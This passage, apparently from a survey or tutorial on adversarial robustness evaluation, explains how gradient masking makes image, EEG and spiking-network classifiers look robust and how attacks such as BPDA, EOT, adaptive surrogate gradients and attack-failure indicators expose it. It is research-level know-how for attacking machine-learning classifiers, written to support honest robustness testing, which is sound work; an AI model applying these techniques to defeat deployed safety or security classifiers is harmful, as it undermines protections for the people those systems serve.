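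A substitute can also bypass a computation that is too long to differentiate. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones before classification. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed attacks through the whole system as too difficult, but BPDA avoided differentiating the step that moves the image.

Another remedy is to search over different variables. If a defence replaces each image with the nearest output of a generator, as Defense-GAN does, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels. Any image found this way is already a generator output, so a perfect version of the defence would leave it unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found such adversarial images for Defense-GAN. However, the actual defence finds the nearest output imperfectly and changed these images, so they had to use BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images.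 The remaining 55% accuracy thus comes from errors in the defence's search.

### Averaging the gradient over randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles models with random outputs. At each step, the attacker runs the model k times on the same input with fresh random choices and follows the average of the k gradients. For a differentiable model, this average estimates the gradient of the expected loss.

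Suppose every entry of the true average gradient is 0.01, for an image with 3,072 pixel values. Each run adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry. The noise in the mean falls with the square root of k, so removing nine tenths of it takes 100 runs:

| Runs averaged | Noise left in each entry | L1 norm of the averaged gradient | Entries with the correct sign |
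|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 246 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 81 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 36 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.0032 | 31 | 99.9% |

The true L1 norm is 30.7, so a single run gives a norm eight times too large and gets almost half of the signs wrong. Averaging more runs makes the estimated gradient smaller and more useful. A random model's gradient norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k, the number of runs averaged, and comparing it with a deterministic model's norm can be misleading.

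Some useful attacks need only a few runs. Stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off neurons, had originally been tested only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, fixed a division by numbers close to zero, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at a bound of 0.031.

The attack must make new random choices at each step. The original tests of the resizing and padding defence used a small, fixed set of random patterns, and the resulting images fooled the model mainly under those patterns. Sampling from the full range reduced accuracy to zero, even when an image counted as misclassified only if the model got it wrong in all ten trials.

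Averaging also helps with some models that aren't random. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library secml-torch, shows this on a network whose layers keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero. The output jumps whenever the set of neurons with the largest activations changes. On five CIFAR-10 images, PGD from another library left accuracy at 100%. A version that kept the best point instead of the last lowered it to 60%, and averaging slope estimates from 300 nearby points lowered it to 20%. Keeping the best point therefore explains half of the drop, and five images are far too few to measure accuracy reliably.

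The earlier loss with ripples, x + 0.05 sin(100x), shows why this works. Its derivative swings between −4 and 6, but the average derivative over all points within 0.03 of x stays between 0.76 and 1.24, so it always has the same sign as the overall slope.

Averaging exact derivatives doesn't help against rounding, because the derivative is zero at nearly every sample and so the average is zero too. The attacker needs either a substitute derivative or the differences in loss between points far enough apart to round to different values.

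### Quantised networks

Quantised networks have this problem in every layer that rounds its activations. Quantisation saves memory and time by storing numbers with few bits, for example as 8-bit integers. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual operation: divide a value by a scale, round it, add an offset and clip the result to the available range. They warn that the zero derivative of rounding can make a quantised model appear resistant to gradient attacks. Rounding only the weights doesn't cause this, because the weights stay fixed during an attack and the input gradient remains exact.

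An early test found that very low-precision networks were much less robust than they appeared. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) added temperature scaling to PGD and brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to zero. Since sign steps ignore the gradient's size, the paper infers that the scaling must have turned some zero entries into nonzero ones. But rescaling can also change the gradient's direction, as with the MIFPE loss, so the drop in accuracy alone does not prove that zero entries had weakened the original attack.

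At 8 bits, a recent test found almost no masking. *AERIAL* (2026) studied networks that classify brain recordings (EEG), including one called EEGNet. It compared three versions: the original with 32-bit numbers, one rounded after training, and one trained with simulated rounding. At a bound of 0.005, robust accuracy was:

| Quantised version of EEGNet | Attack built on the quantised model | Attack built on the 32-bit model |
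|---|---|---|
| Rounded after training | 22.57% | 22.78% |
| Trained with simulated rounding | 22.52% | 22.70% |

Attacks from the 32-bit model did slightly worse than those using the quantised gradients, which suggests that the quantised gradients were still useful. *AERIAL* also reports a cosine similarity of 0.998 between the gradients of the 32-bit model and the one trained with rounding. That is weaker evidence if the simulation used a straight-through derivative, which would make the gradients similar by design. These results used simulated integers, but in a separate check on a real device, EEGNet's accuracy under PGD was 27.78%, compared with 27.58% in simulation.

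The cause is less clear at lower precision. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that low-bit networks resist FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack better at small bounds, but lose accuracy more steeply as the bound grows. It cites earlier work that attributes the resistance to distorted gradients. Adversarial patches, which make large changes to a small area of an image, transferred well from a 32-bit model to 8-, 4- and 2-bit versions. This shows that the low-bit models are still vulnerable, but not that they have adversarial examples within the small pixel-level bounds. Attacking each low-bit model with several substitute derivatives would test that more directly.

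Some newer evaluations combine both approaches. *QCLR* (2026) proposes quantisation as a defence for networks that recognise human actions from joint positions. It tests the defence with PGD and APGD, using a straight-through derivative, and with BASAR, an attack that needs no gradients. BASAR always succeeds by design, so *QCLR* measures how far the attack has to move the joints.

### Spiking networks and the shape of the substitute

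Spiking networks need substitute derivatives even in training. Each neuron keeps a running total of its weighted inputs, called its membrane potential, part of which usually leaks away at each time step. When the potential exceeds a threshold, the neuron outputs a 1, called a spike, and its potential resets. Otherwise it outputs 0. The derivative of this output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist.

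Training therefore uses a surrogate gradient, a smooth bump centred on the threshold. If u is the potential minus the threshold, a common choice is the arctangent surrogate:

g(u) = α / (2 · (1 + (παu/2)²))

α sets the sharpness of the surrogate. With α = 2, the derivative is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1. With α = 10, it is 5 at the threshold and 0.02 at a distance of 1. Increasing α brings the surrogate closer to the real step but leaves almost no gradient for neurons far from firing.

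*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives its bump-shaped surrogate by averaging the change in a neuron's output between two potentials, one on either side of the current one. If the two potentials are 0.1 above and 0.1 below the current one, the slope is 1/0.2 = 5 for any neuron within 0.1 of the threshold and zero for all others. A wider interval gives a lower, broader bump.

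#### Seven shapes for the same model

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, measured how much the surrogate's shape matters. They changed only the surrogate in the backward pass and ran APGD on images the model had classified correctly. The table gives attack success rates for three undefended models. The VGG-16 columns are for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity bound of 0.031, and the last column is for ImageNet at 0.0062.

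| Surrogate | VGG-16, trained as a spiking network | VGG-16, converted from an ordinary network | SEW ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 94.1% | 79.7% |
| Error function | 90.6% | 93.1% | 69.9% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 61.2% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 90.2% | 43.8% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 81.2% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 67.4% |

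An evaluator who used only the fast sigmoid on the first model would have concluded that it resisted more than 80% of attacks. No shape is reliable alone, since the piecewise exponential is nearly useless on both VGG-16 models but the best on the ImageNet model.

Reusing the surrogate from training isn't reliable either. Xu and colleagues tested networks trained with HIRE, a defence for spiking networks that adds crafted noise during training. On CIFAR-10, attacks using HIRE's own surrogate succeeded 98.5% of the time, the highest rate among the eight surrogates tested. On CIFAR-100, they succeeded only 68.0% of the time, compared with 95.9% for attacks using the piecewise linear surrogate.

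*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore runs each attack with several surrogates in turn until one succeeds. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) used the same approach earlier. 20-step PGD reduced one of its models to 19.65% accuracy with the set of surrogates, and to 26.51% when the attack estimated gradients from average firing rates.

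#### A width for each neuron

Each attack in such a set still uses one shape and width for every neuron. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead adapt the width to each neuron, time step and image. They measure how far a surrogate has vanished at a distance |u| from the threshold by the share of its area that lies within that distance. This share is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away. They prove that its expected value stays below a chosen limit A if α is at most C divided by the average of |u|, where the constant C depends on A and the shape.

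For the arctangent and a limit of 0.87, the constant is about 3.1. A neuron whose potential is typically 0.5 from its threshold gets α ≈ 6, and one that is typically 0.05 away gets α ≈ 61. The attack keeps a running average of |u| and updates α at every step, so each surrogate is as sharp as the limit allows. Wang and colleagues combine this with SA-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum and a separate step size for each pixel value that limits how far the value can move in one step.

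They tested the method on adversarially trained spiking networks at an L-infinity bound of 8/255. Attack success rates were:

| Network and data | APGD, training surrogate | APGD, adaptive surrogate | SA-PGD, adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neurons, CIFAR-10 | 75.38% | 84.06% | 88.44% |
| Standard neurons, CIFAR-100 | 88.22% | 91.60% | 93.19% |
| Standard neurons, event-camera version of CIFAR-10 | 36.10% | 47.00% | 49.10% |
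| Parallel spiking neurons, CIFAR-10 | 78.49% | 97.25% | 98.56% |
| Standard neurons, random input spikes, CIFAR-10 | 59.55% | 60.70% | 62.84% |

The network with parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset, looked about as robust as the others under the training surrogate but had almost no robustness under the adaptive one. Wang and colleagues call this false robustness. They used EOT for the network with random input spikes, where an older method that combines firing rates with spike timing did slightly better than theirs, at 63.60%.

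Choosing a better fixed width accounts for much of the improvement. On the first network in the table, SA-PGD succeeded on 75.11% of images with the training surrogate, on 84.04% with the best fixed width for the arctangent, and on 88.44% with adaptive widths.

Wang and colleagues also dispute earlier rankings of attacks. In their tests, two surrogate methods that earlier papers had reported as improvements did worse than the ordinary training surrogate. They argue that those papers ran PGD for only ten steps, which favors methods that raise the loss quickly at first. Their own success rates were still rising slightly after 1,000 steps, so even these figures probably overstate the networks' robustness.

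### Does masking explain the robustness of spiking networks?

The gradient norm of a spiking network depends on the surrogate derivative as well as the model. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses the arctangent shape with α = 2 but reduces its peak from 1 to 0.3. In a network with five spiking layers, no skip connections and no derivative through the reset, that change multiplies the input gradient by 0.3⁵, which makes its norm about 400 times smaller. The model and the direction of every PGD step stay the same. Changing the surrogate's width also alters the direction, because it changes how much each neuron contributes relative to the others.

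This makes it hard to tell why some spiking networks look robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) finds that undefended SEW-ResNets resist attacks about as well as several published defences, and suggests that sparse input gradients are the reason. It relies on a theoretical result that the gap in harm between adversarial perturbations and random noise shrinks when fewer gradient entries are nonzero. The paper also checks gradient norms to rule out masking, but a norm that hasn't vanished shows only that the surrogate passes a signal back, and that signal can still point in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues, using the arctangent surrogate, fooled an undefended SEW ResNet-18 on 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images, though differences in training and attack settings could explain some of the disagreement between the two papers.

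Some defences change the neuron potentials that the surrogate depends on. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) trains neurons to keep their potentials away from the threshold and adds noise to their firing. A small change to the input should then flip fewer spikes, which would be real robustness. However, a surrogate of fixed width is nearly flat at these potentials, which weakens the attack without protecting the model. An attack that adapts its widths to the new potentials and averages over the noise could separate the two effects.

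The same caution applies to small differences between defences. Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, report 8.09% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, compared with 2.04% for the best earlier defence. They also test for obfuscated gradients, but the six-point gap is smaller than the differences Xu and colleagues often found when they changed the surrogate.

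Kang and Baek (2026) found in *Fluently Lying* that a stronger attack on an object detector seemed to do less damage. Ten-step PGD lowered the accuracy of the spiking detector EMS-YOLO by 92.0%, while 100-step APGD lowered it by 89.4%. They reject masking as the cause, partly because longer PGD runs removed steadily more detections. The loss function supports this, since the attack minimises the detector's total confidence, not accuracy directly. By that measure APGD was far stronger, removing 89.0% of detections compared with 29.0% for PGD. The reversal in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of masking, but it doesn't show that the surrogate gradient is accurate either. Repeating the attack with other surrogates would test that.

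## What should be recorded during an attack, and how is each pattern read?

Robust accuracy alone doesn't show which of the problems described so far, if any, affected an attack. Most of them leave traces in numbers the attack computes anyway, so recording these numbers takes little extra computation. For every image, an evaluator should log the following at every step:

- the loss, with a note of which loss it is
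- the logit margin, which shows how close the model is to an error whatever loss the attack follows
- the gradient norm (L1 for an L-infinity bound, L2 for an L2 bound), taken before the attack applies the sign or divides by the length
- the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero
- the distance moved, both since the last step and from the original image
- whether the model has misclassified any point so far

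Averaging the gradient norm over many images can hide a failure. In the ballot study, one small network had a zero gradient on all 500 marks but on none of the 500 non-marks, so its average norm was above zero even though PGD could not move half of the images. If the software averages the loss over a batch, the evaluator has to multiply each image's norm by the batch size before comparing runs.

SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients* shows how to use a log to narrow down why an attack failed. It runs a 200-step attack on a network trained with defensive distillation, using three MNIST images, and records the loss and gradient norm at each step. Robust accuracy stays at 100%. The tutorial gives two possible explanations, a step size that is too small and a gradient of zero. The 200 steps of 0.005 add up to 1.0, more than three times the bound of 0.3, so short steps can't be the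 reason. Replacing cross-entropy with a difference of logits lowers robust accuracy to zero.

### Five patterns in the log

The table lists five common patterns for an attack that has failed.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient is zero from the first step | Saturated softmax, or an operation such as rounding | Differentiate the logit margin instead. If the result is nonzero, the softmax is the cause. If not, look for the layer where the gradient disappears. | Margin-based loss for a saturated softmax, substitute derivative (BPDA) for rounding |
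| Gradient falls to zero during the run | Saddle or flat region inside the bound, or a step into a saturated region | Check whether pixel values could still move further. Repeat with new starts and a shorter first step. | Restarts, or a different loss |
| Gradient is very large | Large logits, ripples in the loss, or noise from a random model | Divide the logit margin by its gradient norm, which cancels the scale of the logits. Recompute the gradient at the same point and at nearby points. | None for large logits if the attack uses sign steps. Average the gradient for ripples or noise. |
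| Gradient is normal but the loss is flat | Steps too short, pixel values already at their limits, or a poor substitute derivative | Check the distance moved. Compare the gradient with measured changes in the loss. | Longer steps or a better substitute. If the attack has converged, other losses, target classes and starts. |
| Gradient is normal but the loss jumps | Steps too long, a random model, or a bumpy loss surface | Run the same image through the model twice, then halve the step size. | Averaging for randomness, shorter steps or averaging over nearby points otherwise |

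No fixed number separates a normal input gradient norm from a large or small one, because the norm depends on the loss and the scale of the logits. A useful reference is the norm for the same model and loss on images where the attack succeeds.

Reading several log entries together gives more information than the gradient norm alone. In the earlier example with two pixel values, PGD stalled at (0.2, 0.2) with a gradient of zero and a positive margin. The distance log would show that both values had moved only half as far as the bound of 0.4 allows, so the attack had stopped inside the allowed region and a new start was worth trying. At the successful end point, both values were at their limits and the gradient was large.

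A robust model also produces the fourth pattern, in which the gradient has a normal size and the loss stops rising because the pixel values have reached their limits. An attack on a model with imbalanced gradients can produce exactly the same log, so a different attack is needed before judging whether the model is robust.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of diagnosis into six automatic checks, each with a suggested repair:

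| Indicator | It fires when | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The input gradient has a norm of zero, or computing it causes an error | Substitute derivative (BPDA) |
| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average | Averaging (EOT) |
| 3. Silent success | The final point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
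| 4. Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps contributed 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | More or longer steps |
| 5. Transfer failure | The altered image fools the surrogate that the attacker used, but not the real model | Attack the complete defence |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation bound | Different loss |

Indicator 4 uses the best loss found so far instead of the current loss, so recovering from a temporary setback doesn't count as progress.

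Before the attack, the evaluator computes indicators 1 and 2 on ten images and makes any needed repairs. After attacking all the images, the evaluator checks indicators 3, 4 and 5 and repeats the attack on the affected images. If none of them is positive and the attack still fails, the evaluator computes indicator 6, again on ten images. For indicators 1, 2 and 6, one positive among the ten images is enough to report a problem.

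*Indicators of Attack Failure* explains in its appendix how the thresholds were set. On the two models with unstable losses, the average relative change in the loss was 0.41 and 1.00. On the others it was at most about 0.03, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the two groups. The paper used the same models to choose the thresholds and to test the method, so it is unclear how well the thresholds suit other models.

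Each indicator misses some cases. Indicator 1 does not detect a gradient that is tiny but not zero, one that has lost the true-class term to rounding, or one that becomes zero only later in the run. Ten images can also be too few. In the ballot study, a ResNet-20 had a zero gradient on 179 of 1,000 images, so a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 14% of the time.

Indicator 2 covers only the immediate surroundings of the image. Pintor and colleagues chose a radius of 0.001 to match the attack's step size, but the radius is measured in L2 and the step size in L-infinity. On a CIFAR-10 image, a sign step of 0.003 has an L2 length of about 0.17, 170 times the radius. The indicator therefore detects random outputs and very closely spaced jumps, but can miss wider ripples that would still trap PGD.

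Indicator 4 is triggered when an attack is still making progress in its last ten steps. In a ten-step attack, those steps are the whole run, so any progress triggers it. An attack that never moves counts as converged, because it makes no progress in its last ten steps. The distilled network scored exactly 0 on this measure. Indicator 5 is not triggered if the attack also fails on the surrogate.

### Seven defences before and after repair

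Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then repaired the attacks. They also ran APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, without repairs. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Indicators that fired | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
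| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble diversity | 4, 6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 4, 6 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| JPEG compression | 1, 5 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Deep neural rejection | 4, 6 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

For distillation, the repair was to use the logits instead of the saturated softmax. For ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to make different errors, the only change needed was to run 100 steps instead of ten. For k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, Pintor and colleagues averaged the attack over 2,000 random points around the image, returned the best point and ran more steps. Indicators 4 and 6 still fired on a few images, so 0.09 is probably too high.

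Turning a Weakness into a Strength adds detectors that reject an image when the classifier's decision behaves unusually under small changes. Pintor and colleagues tested one of these detectors. The original attack added the raw gradient multiplied by a step size of 0.01, whereas standard PGD uses the gradient's sign. The gradients were so small that the attack made little progress. If a gradient entry is 0.001, 50 steps move the pixel value by 0.0005, far less than the bound of 0.031. Restoring the normalised step and doubling the number of steps lowered robust accuracy from 0.77 to 0.01.

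A log of the distance moved would have exposed the mistake at once. The same mistake affected deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs. Of the seven, only deep neural rejection had not previously been shown to be wrongly evaluated. The other six were already known failures when Pintor and colleagues chose them, so they show that the indicators detect familiar mistakes but give little evidence that they would detect unfamiliar ones.

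Running APGD with both cross-entropy and DLR would have been enough for four of the seven defences. On distillation, ensemble diversity and the two defences with detection, the better of the two results was within two percentage points of the repaired attack. Neither loss was reliable alone. DLR succeeded on the distilled network, where cross-entropy failed completely, but did far worse than cross-entropy on both detectors. On deep neural rejection, the scores of all the classes were often nearly equal, which made the denominator of DLR extremely small.

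Diagnosis helped most on the remaining three defences, which contain random, discontinuous or non-differentiable operations. For JPEG compression, APGD could only attack the network without the compression and transfer the resulting inputs to the full defence, which left robust accuracy at 0.51. The repaired attack used substitute derivatives for the compression and for an added output layer that makes the gradient misleading.

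None of the indicators fired in the evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, which had robust accuracies of 0 and 0.48. None fired for a linear detector of Android malware either, whose accuracy was 58% when the attacker could add five objects to an app and 0% when the attacker could add 25. If no indicator fires, the attack ran without a known fault, but the model may still be easy to fool with a larger budget or another attack.

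### Software that discards successful attacks

Indicator 3 came from a fault that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD implementations of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All of them returned the last point of the run, even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. On k-Winners-Take-All, this happened for 23 of the 100 images. Counting those images as misclassified would have lowered the model's robust accuracy from 0.67 to 0.44 without further computation. The fault also affected 12% of the files in a test on the Windows malware detector MalConv.

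AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when the evaluator attacks the model directly. But if the evaluator runs the attack on a surrogate and then tests the resulting images on the real model, AutoAttack will have discarded perturbations that nearly fooled the surrogate and might have fooled the real model.

Logging whether any point along the attack's path was adversarial is enough for a deterministic model. With a randomized model, a single error may be due to chance, so the evaluator should run the saved image through the model several more times.

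### The alarm on six robust models

Indicator 6 is the least convincing of the six. Pintor and colleagues applied APGD to six published robust models, five of them from RobustBench. The indicator fired on every one, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

| Model | Unbounded failures of 10, cross-entropy | Unbounded failures of 10, DLR | Lower robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
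| Stutz and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Ding and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 0.64 |

If the bounded attacks had failed on these models, stronger attacks should lower the accuracies a lot. Gomes's measurements suggest that they don't for three of the models. Under the full AutoAttack, the models by Carmon, Sehwag and Wu had accuracies of 57.0%, 54.5% and 57.0%, all within about three points of the figures above. Differences this small are within sampling error for tests on 100 or 200 images.

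Gomes also ran PGD without a perturbation bound, and it reduced the accuracy of all three models to 0%. The failures that Pintor and colleagues saw therefore seem to come at least partly from how APGD behaves with a very large bound. Its first step grows with the bound and can move the image into a distant flat region, as may have happened with VGG-16 in the ballot study. A flat region that far away doesn't affect an attack limited to 8/255.

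Ma and colleagues, however, measured 41.51% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a model trained with MMA, the method Ding and colleagues introduced. That is about five points below the table's figure for the model by Ding and colleagues. So the indicator fired least on the model with the largest known overestimate. Gomes did not test the models by Stutz and Rebuffi, so his results don't show whether the indicator was right to fire on them. For leading RobustBench models in general, though, the attacks that Xie and colleagues later recommended lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.15 points beyond AutoAttack.

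If an attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation size, that is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the robust accuracy measured at a small bound is wrong.

### Warning signs from comparing attacks

Other checks compare the results of several attacks. Athalye, Carlini and their colleagues published lists of results to expect when gradients are useful, which Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, combined into seven:

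1. Attacks with many steps beat one-step attacks.
2. White-box attacks beat black-box attacks.
3. Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't.
4. Attacks without a bound succeed on every image.
5. More steps raise the success rate.
6. A larger bound raises the success rate.
7. White-box attacks beat attacks transferred from a similar substitute model.

A violation of any of these is a warning sign. Items 5 and 6 need some care, because a success rate can't rise once it reaches 100%, and extra steps stop helping once an attack has converged on a robust model.

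Boenisch and colleagues applied the list to MNIST networks trained with differential privacy, which clips the weight updates and adds noise to them to limit what the network reveals about any one training example. For three of these networks, PGD's success rate levelled off as they added steps or enlarged the bound. Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, fooled the same networks on 81% to 95% of images at an L2 distance of 1, compared with 19% for an ordinary network of the same design. Transferred attacks also worked unusually well.

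Even so, all three networks passed the fourth check. Carlini and Wagner's attack, run for 20,000 steps with no bound on the perturbation, succeeded on every image. This shows that one attack could eventually find an error, but not that PGD, the attack in doubt, could do so.

Boenisch and colleagues found that most of the gradients inside these networks were zero and the rest were extremely large. They did not measure this at the input, but an input gradient with the same mixture could have an unremarkable norm. The share of zero entries would reveal the mixture.

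Gomes's CIFAR-10 results show that a model can easily pass most of the checks on the list. The accuracies are for an L-infinity bound of 8/255, except those for unbounded PGD. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Unbounded PGD | AutoAttack | Mean L2 norm, cross-entropy | Cosine similarity |
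|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ε = 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39% | 0% | 27.5% | 0.0204 | 0.72 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 66.5% | 59.0% | 65% | 0% | 57.0% | 0.0104 | 0.68 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67% | 0% | 39.0% | 0.0207 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73% | 4% | 39.0% | 0.0222 | 0.45 |
| Training with clipped weight gradients | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0.1014 | 0.12 |
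| Standard training | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0680 | 0.06 |

On the feature scattering model, PGD beat FGSM, unbounded PGD succeeded on every image, and the gradient-free attack SPSA beat PGD by only half a point, too little to count as a warning. But PGD overestimated the model's robust accuracy by 28.5 points. The model trained with clipped weight gradients clearly passed all three comparisons, and PGD still overestimated its robust accuracy by 11.5 points.

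Gomes suggests catching such cases by looking at the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack. It was 7.5 and 9.5 points for the first two models in the table, but between 32 and 54 points for the other four. The gap is also large for the standard network, even though PGD already fools it completely. Because the comparison requires running AutoAttack, evaluators can use it only to explain an overestimate they have already corrected.

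### Warnings in AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack now prints a warning for certain problems, such as random outputs or zero gradients. RobustBench automates the third check on the list. According to Pintor and colleagues, it marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based parts.

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each part of AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an L-infinity bound of 8/255. On three adversarially trained models, adding Square Attack after the other attacks changed the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points and nearly doubled the running time. On a sparse ResNet-18 with obfuscated gradients, adding Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%, while the minimum-norm attack FAB added nothing.

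Square Attack is therefore more useful as an alarm than as a way to improve the estimate for ordinary robust models. The alarm depends on Square Attack succeeding within its 5,000 queries, and it can fail when both kinds of attack do badly, as they did on the randomised combination of denoising front ends that Boytsov and colleagues built. A warning about zero gradients would not help in that case either.

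### Comparing the predicted and actual rise in loss

A cheaper test asks whether the gradient predicts what happens when the attack takes a step. In *Slope* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues divide the rise that the gradient predicts for one normalised step by the rise that actually occurs:

S = (step size × dual norm of the gradient) / (loss after the step − loss before it)

A negative value means that the loss fell when it should have risen. *Slope* treats 1 or more as ideal, and a value between 0 and 1 as usable, because the loss then rises faster than predicted. The examples it shows are:

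| Model and loss | S |
|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | −0.002 |
| Distillation, cross-entropy | 0.000 |
| Distillation, logits | 1.003 |
| Standard training | 0.260 |
| Adversarial training | 1.188 |

The measure correctly separates the two attacks with obfuscated gradients from the other three. The two distillation rows show that the measure depends on the loss as well as the model.

However, its scale is one-sided. A value of 100 would count as ideal, even though the loss would have risen by only 1% of the predicted amount. For the earlier loss with ripples, x + 0.05 sin(100x), the derivative at 0 is 6, so a step of 0.03 should raise the loss by 0.18. It raises it by only 0.037. S is about 4.9, which would not count as a warning sign, even though most of the gradient comes from a ripple that the step has already crossed. The actual rise divided by the predicted rise would be easier to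 interpret, since both a poor prediction and a falling loss would give a value well below 1.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee success either. In the earlier example with one input value and imbalanced gradients, the margin loss is linear up to the point where PGD stops, so S is exactly 1 at every step even though the attack moves in the wrong direction.

The cosine similarity in Gomes's table tests the direction over a longer distance. The PGD-trained model and the feature scattering model have almost the same gradient norm, 0.0204 and 0.0207, but similarities of 0.72 and 0.48. Gomes found that this similarity and the one between successive PGD perturbations were his best measures of masking. Normal values vary between architectures, so an evaluator needs a trusted model of the same type to compare against. The similarity also relies on PGD's result being right, so it is high even if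 PGD and FGSM both move in the same wrong direction.

### Finite differences against the computed gradient

Finite differences can show whether the computed gradient is correct at all. The evaluator picks a direction v of length one and a small distance η, and measures the slope from two values of the loss:

slope ≈ (loss(x + ηv) − loss(x − ηv)) / (2η)

The same slope, calculated from the gradient, should be v_1g_1 + … + v_dg_d. If the two values differ greatly, either the derivative is wrong or the loss bends or jumps within the distance η.

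The test can miss a problem if η is too small. The earlier classifier that rounds a pixel value to the nearest 0.1 had a computed derivative of zero at 0.525. With η = 0.01, both test points round to 0.5, so the measured slope is also zero and the test misses the problem. With η = 0.05, they round to 0.6 and 0.5, and the measured slope of the margin is −5, which reveals the problem. Saturation can also hide a problem at any small η, because the cross-entropy rounds to zero at both points. Measuring the slope of the logit margin avoids this.

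Guesmi and Shafique (2025) use finite differences to argue that their defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. DRIFT puts four small learned filters in front of a frozen classifier and uses them at random. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so that averaging them helps an attacker less.

Guesmi and Shafique measured the L2 norm of the loss gradient on a vision transformer for ImageNet. The median was 1.67, and 90% of values were between 0.44 and 5.72. They then compared computed and measured slopes along ten random directions per image, for η = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they interpret as evidence that the gradients are informative.

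The norms rule out a vanished gradient, but the small differences are much weaker evidence because slopes along random directions are tiny in so many dimensions. A color image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a gradient with a norm of 1.67 has a typical slope of 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004, along a random direction. The reported error is at least as large as the slope being checked.

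The accompanying loss plot has a similar weakness. It shows a smooth surface for moves of up to 3/255 along two random directions of length one. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full bound of 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6.1, roughly 500 times the largest move plotted along either direction.

Guesmi and Shafique also tested a substitute gradient, which treats the filters as the identity function instead of using their exact derivatives. The substitute seems less useful than the exact gradient. On the same transformer, PGD with averaging left 56.7% robust accuracy with exact derivatives and 64.2% with the substitute. The lower figure is the better estimate of the defence's robustness, so the exact gradient is the one to check.

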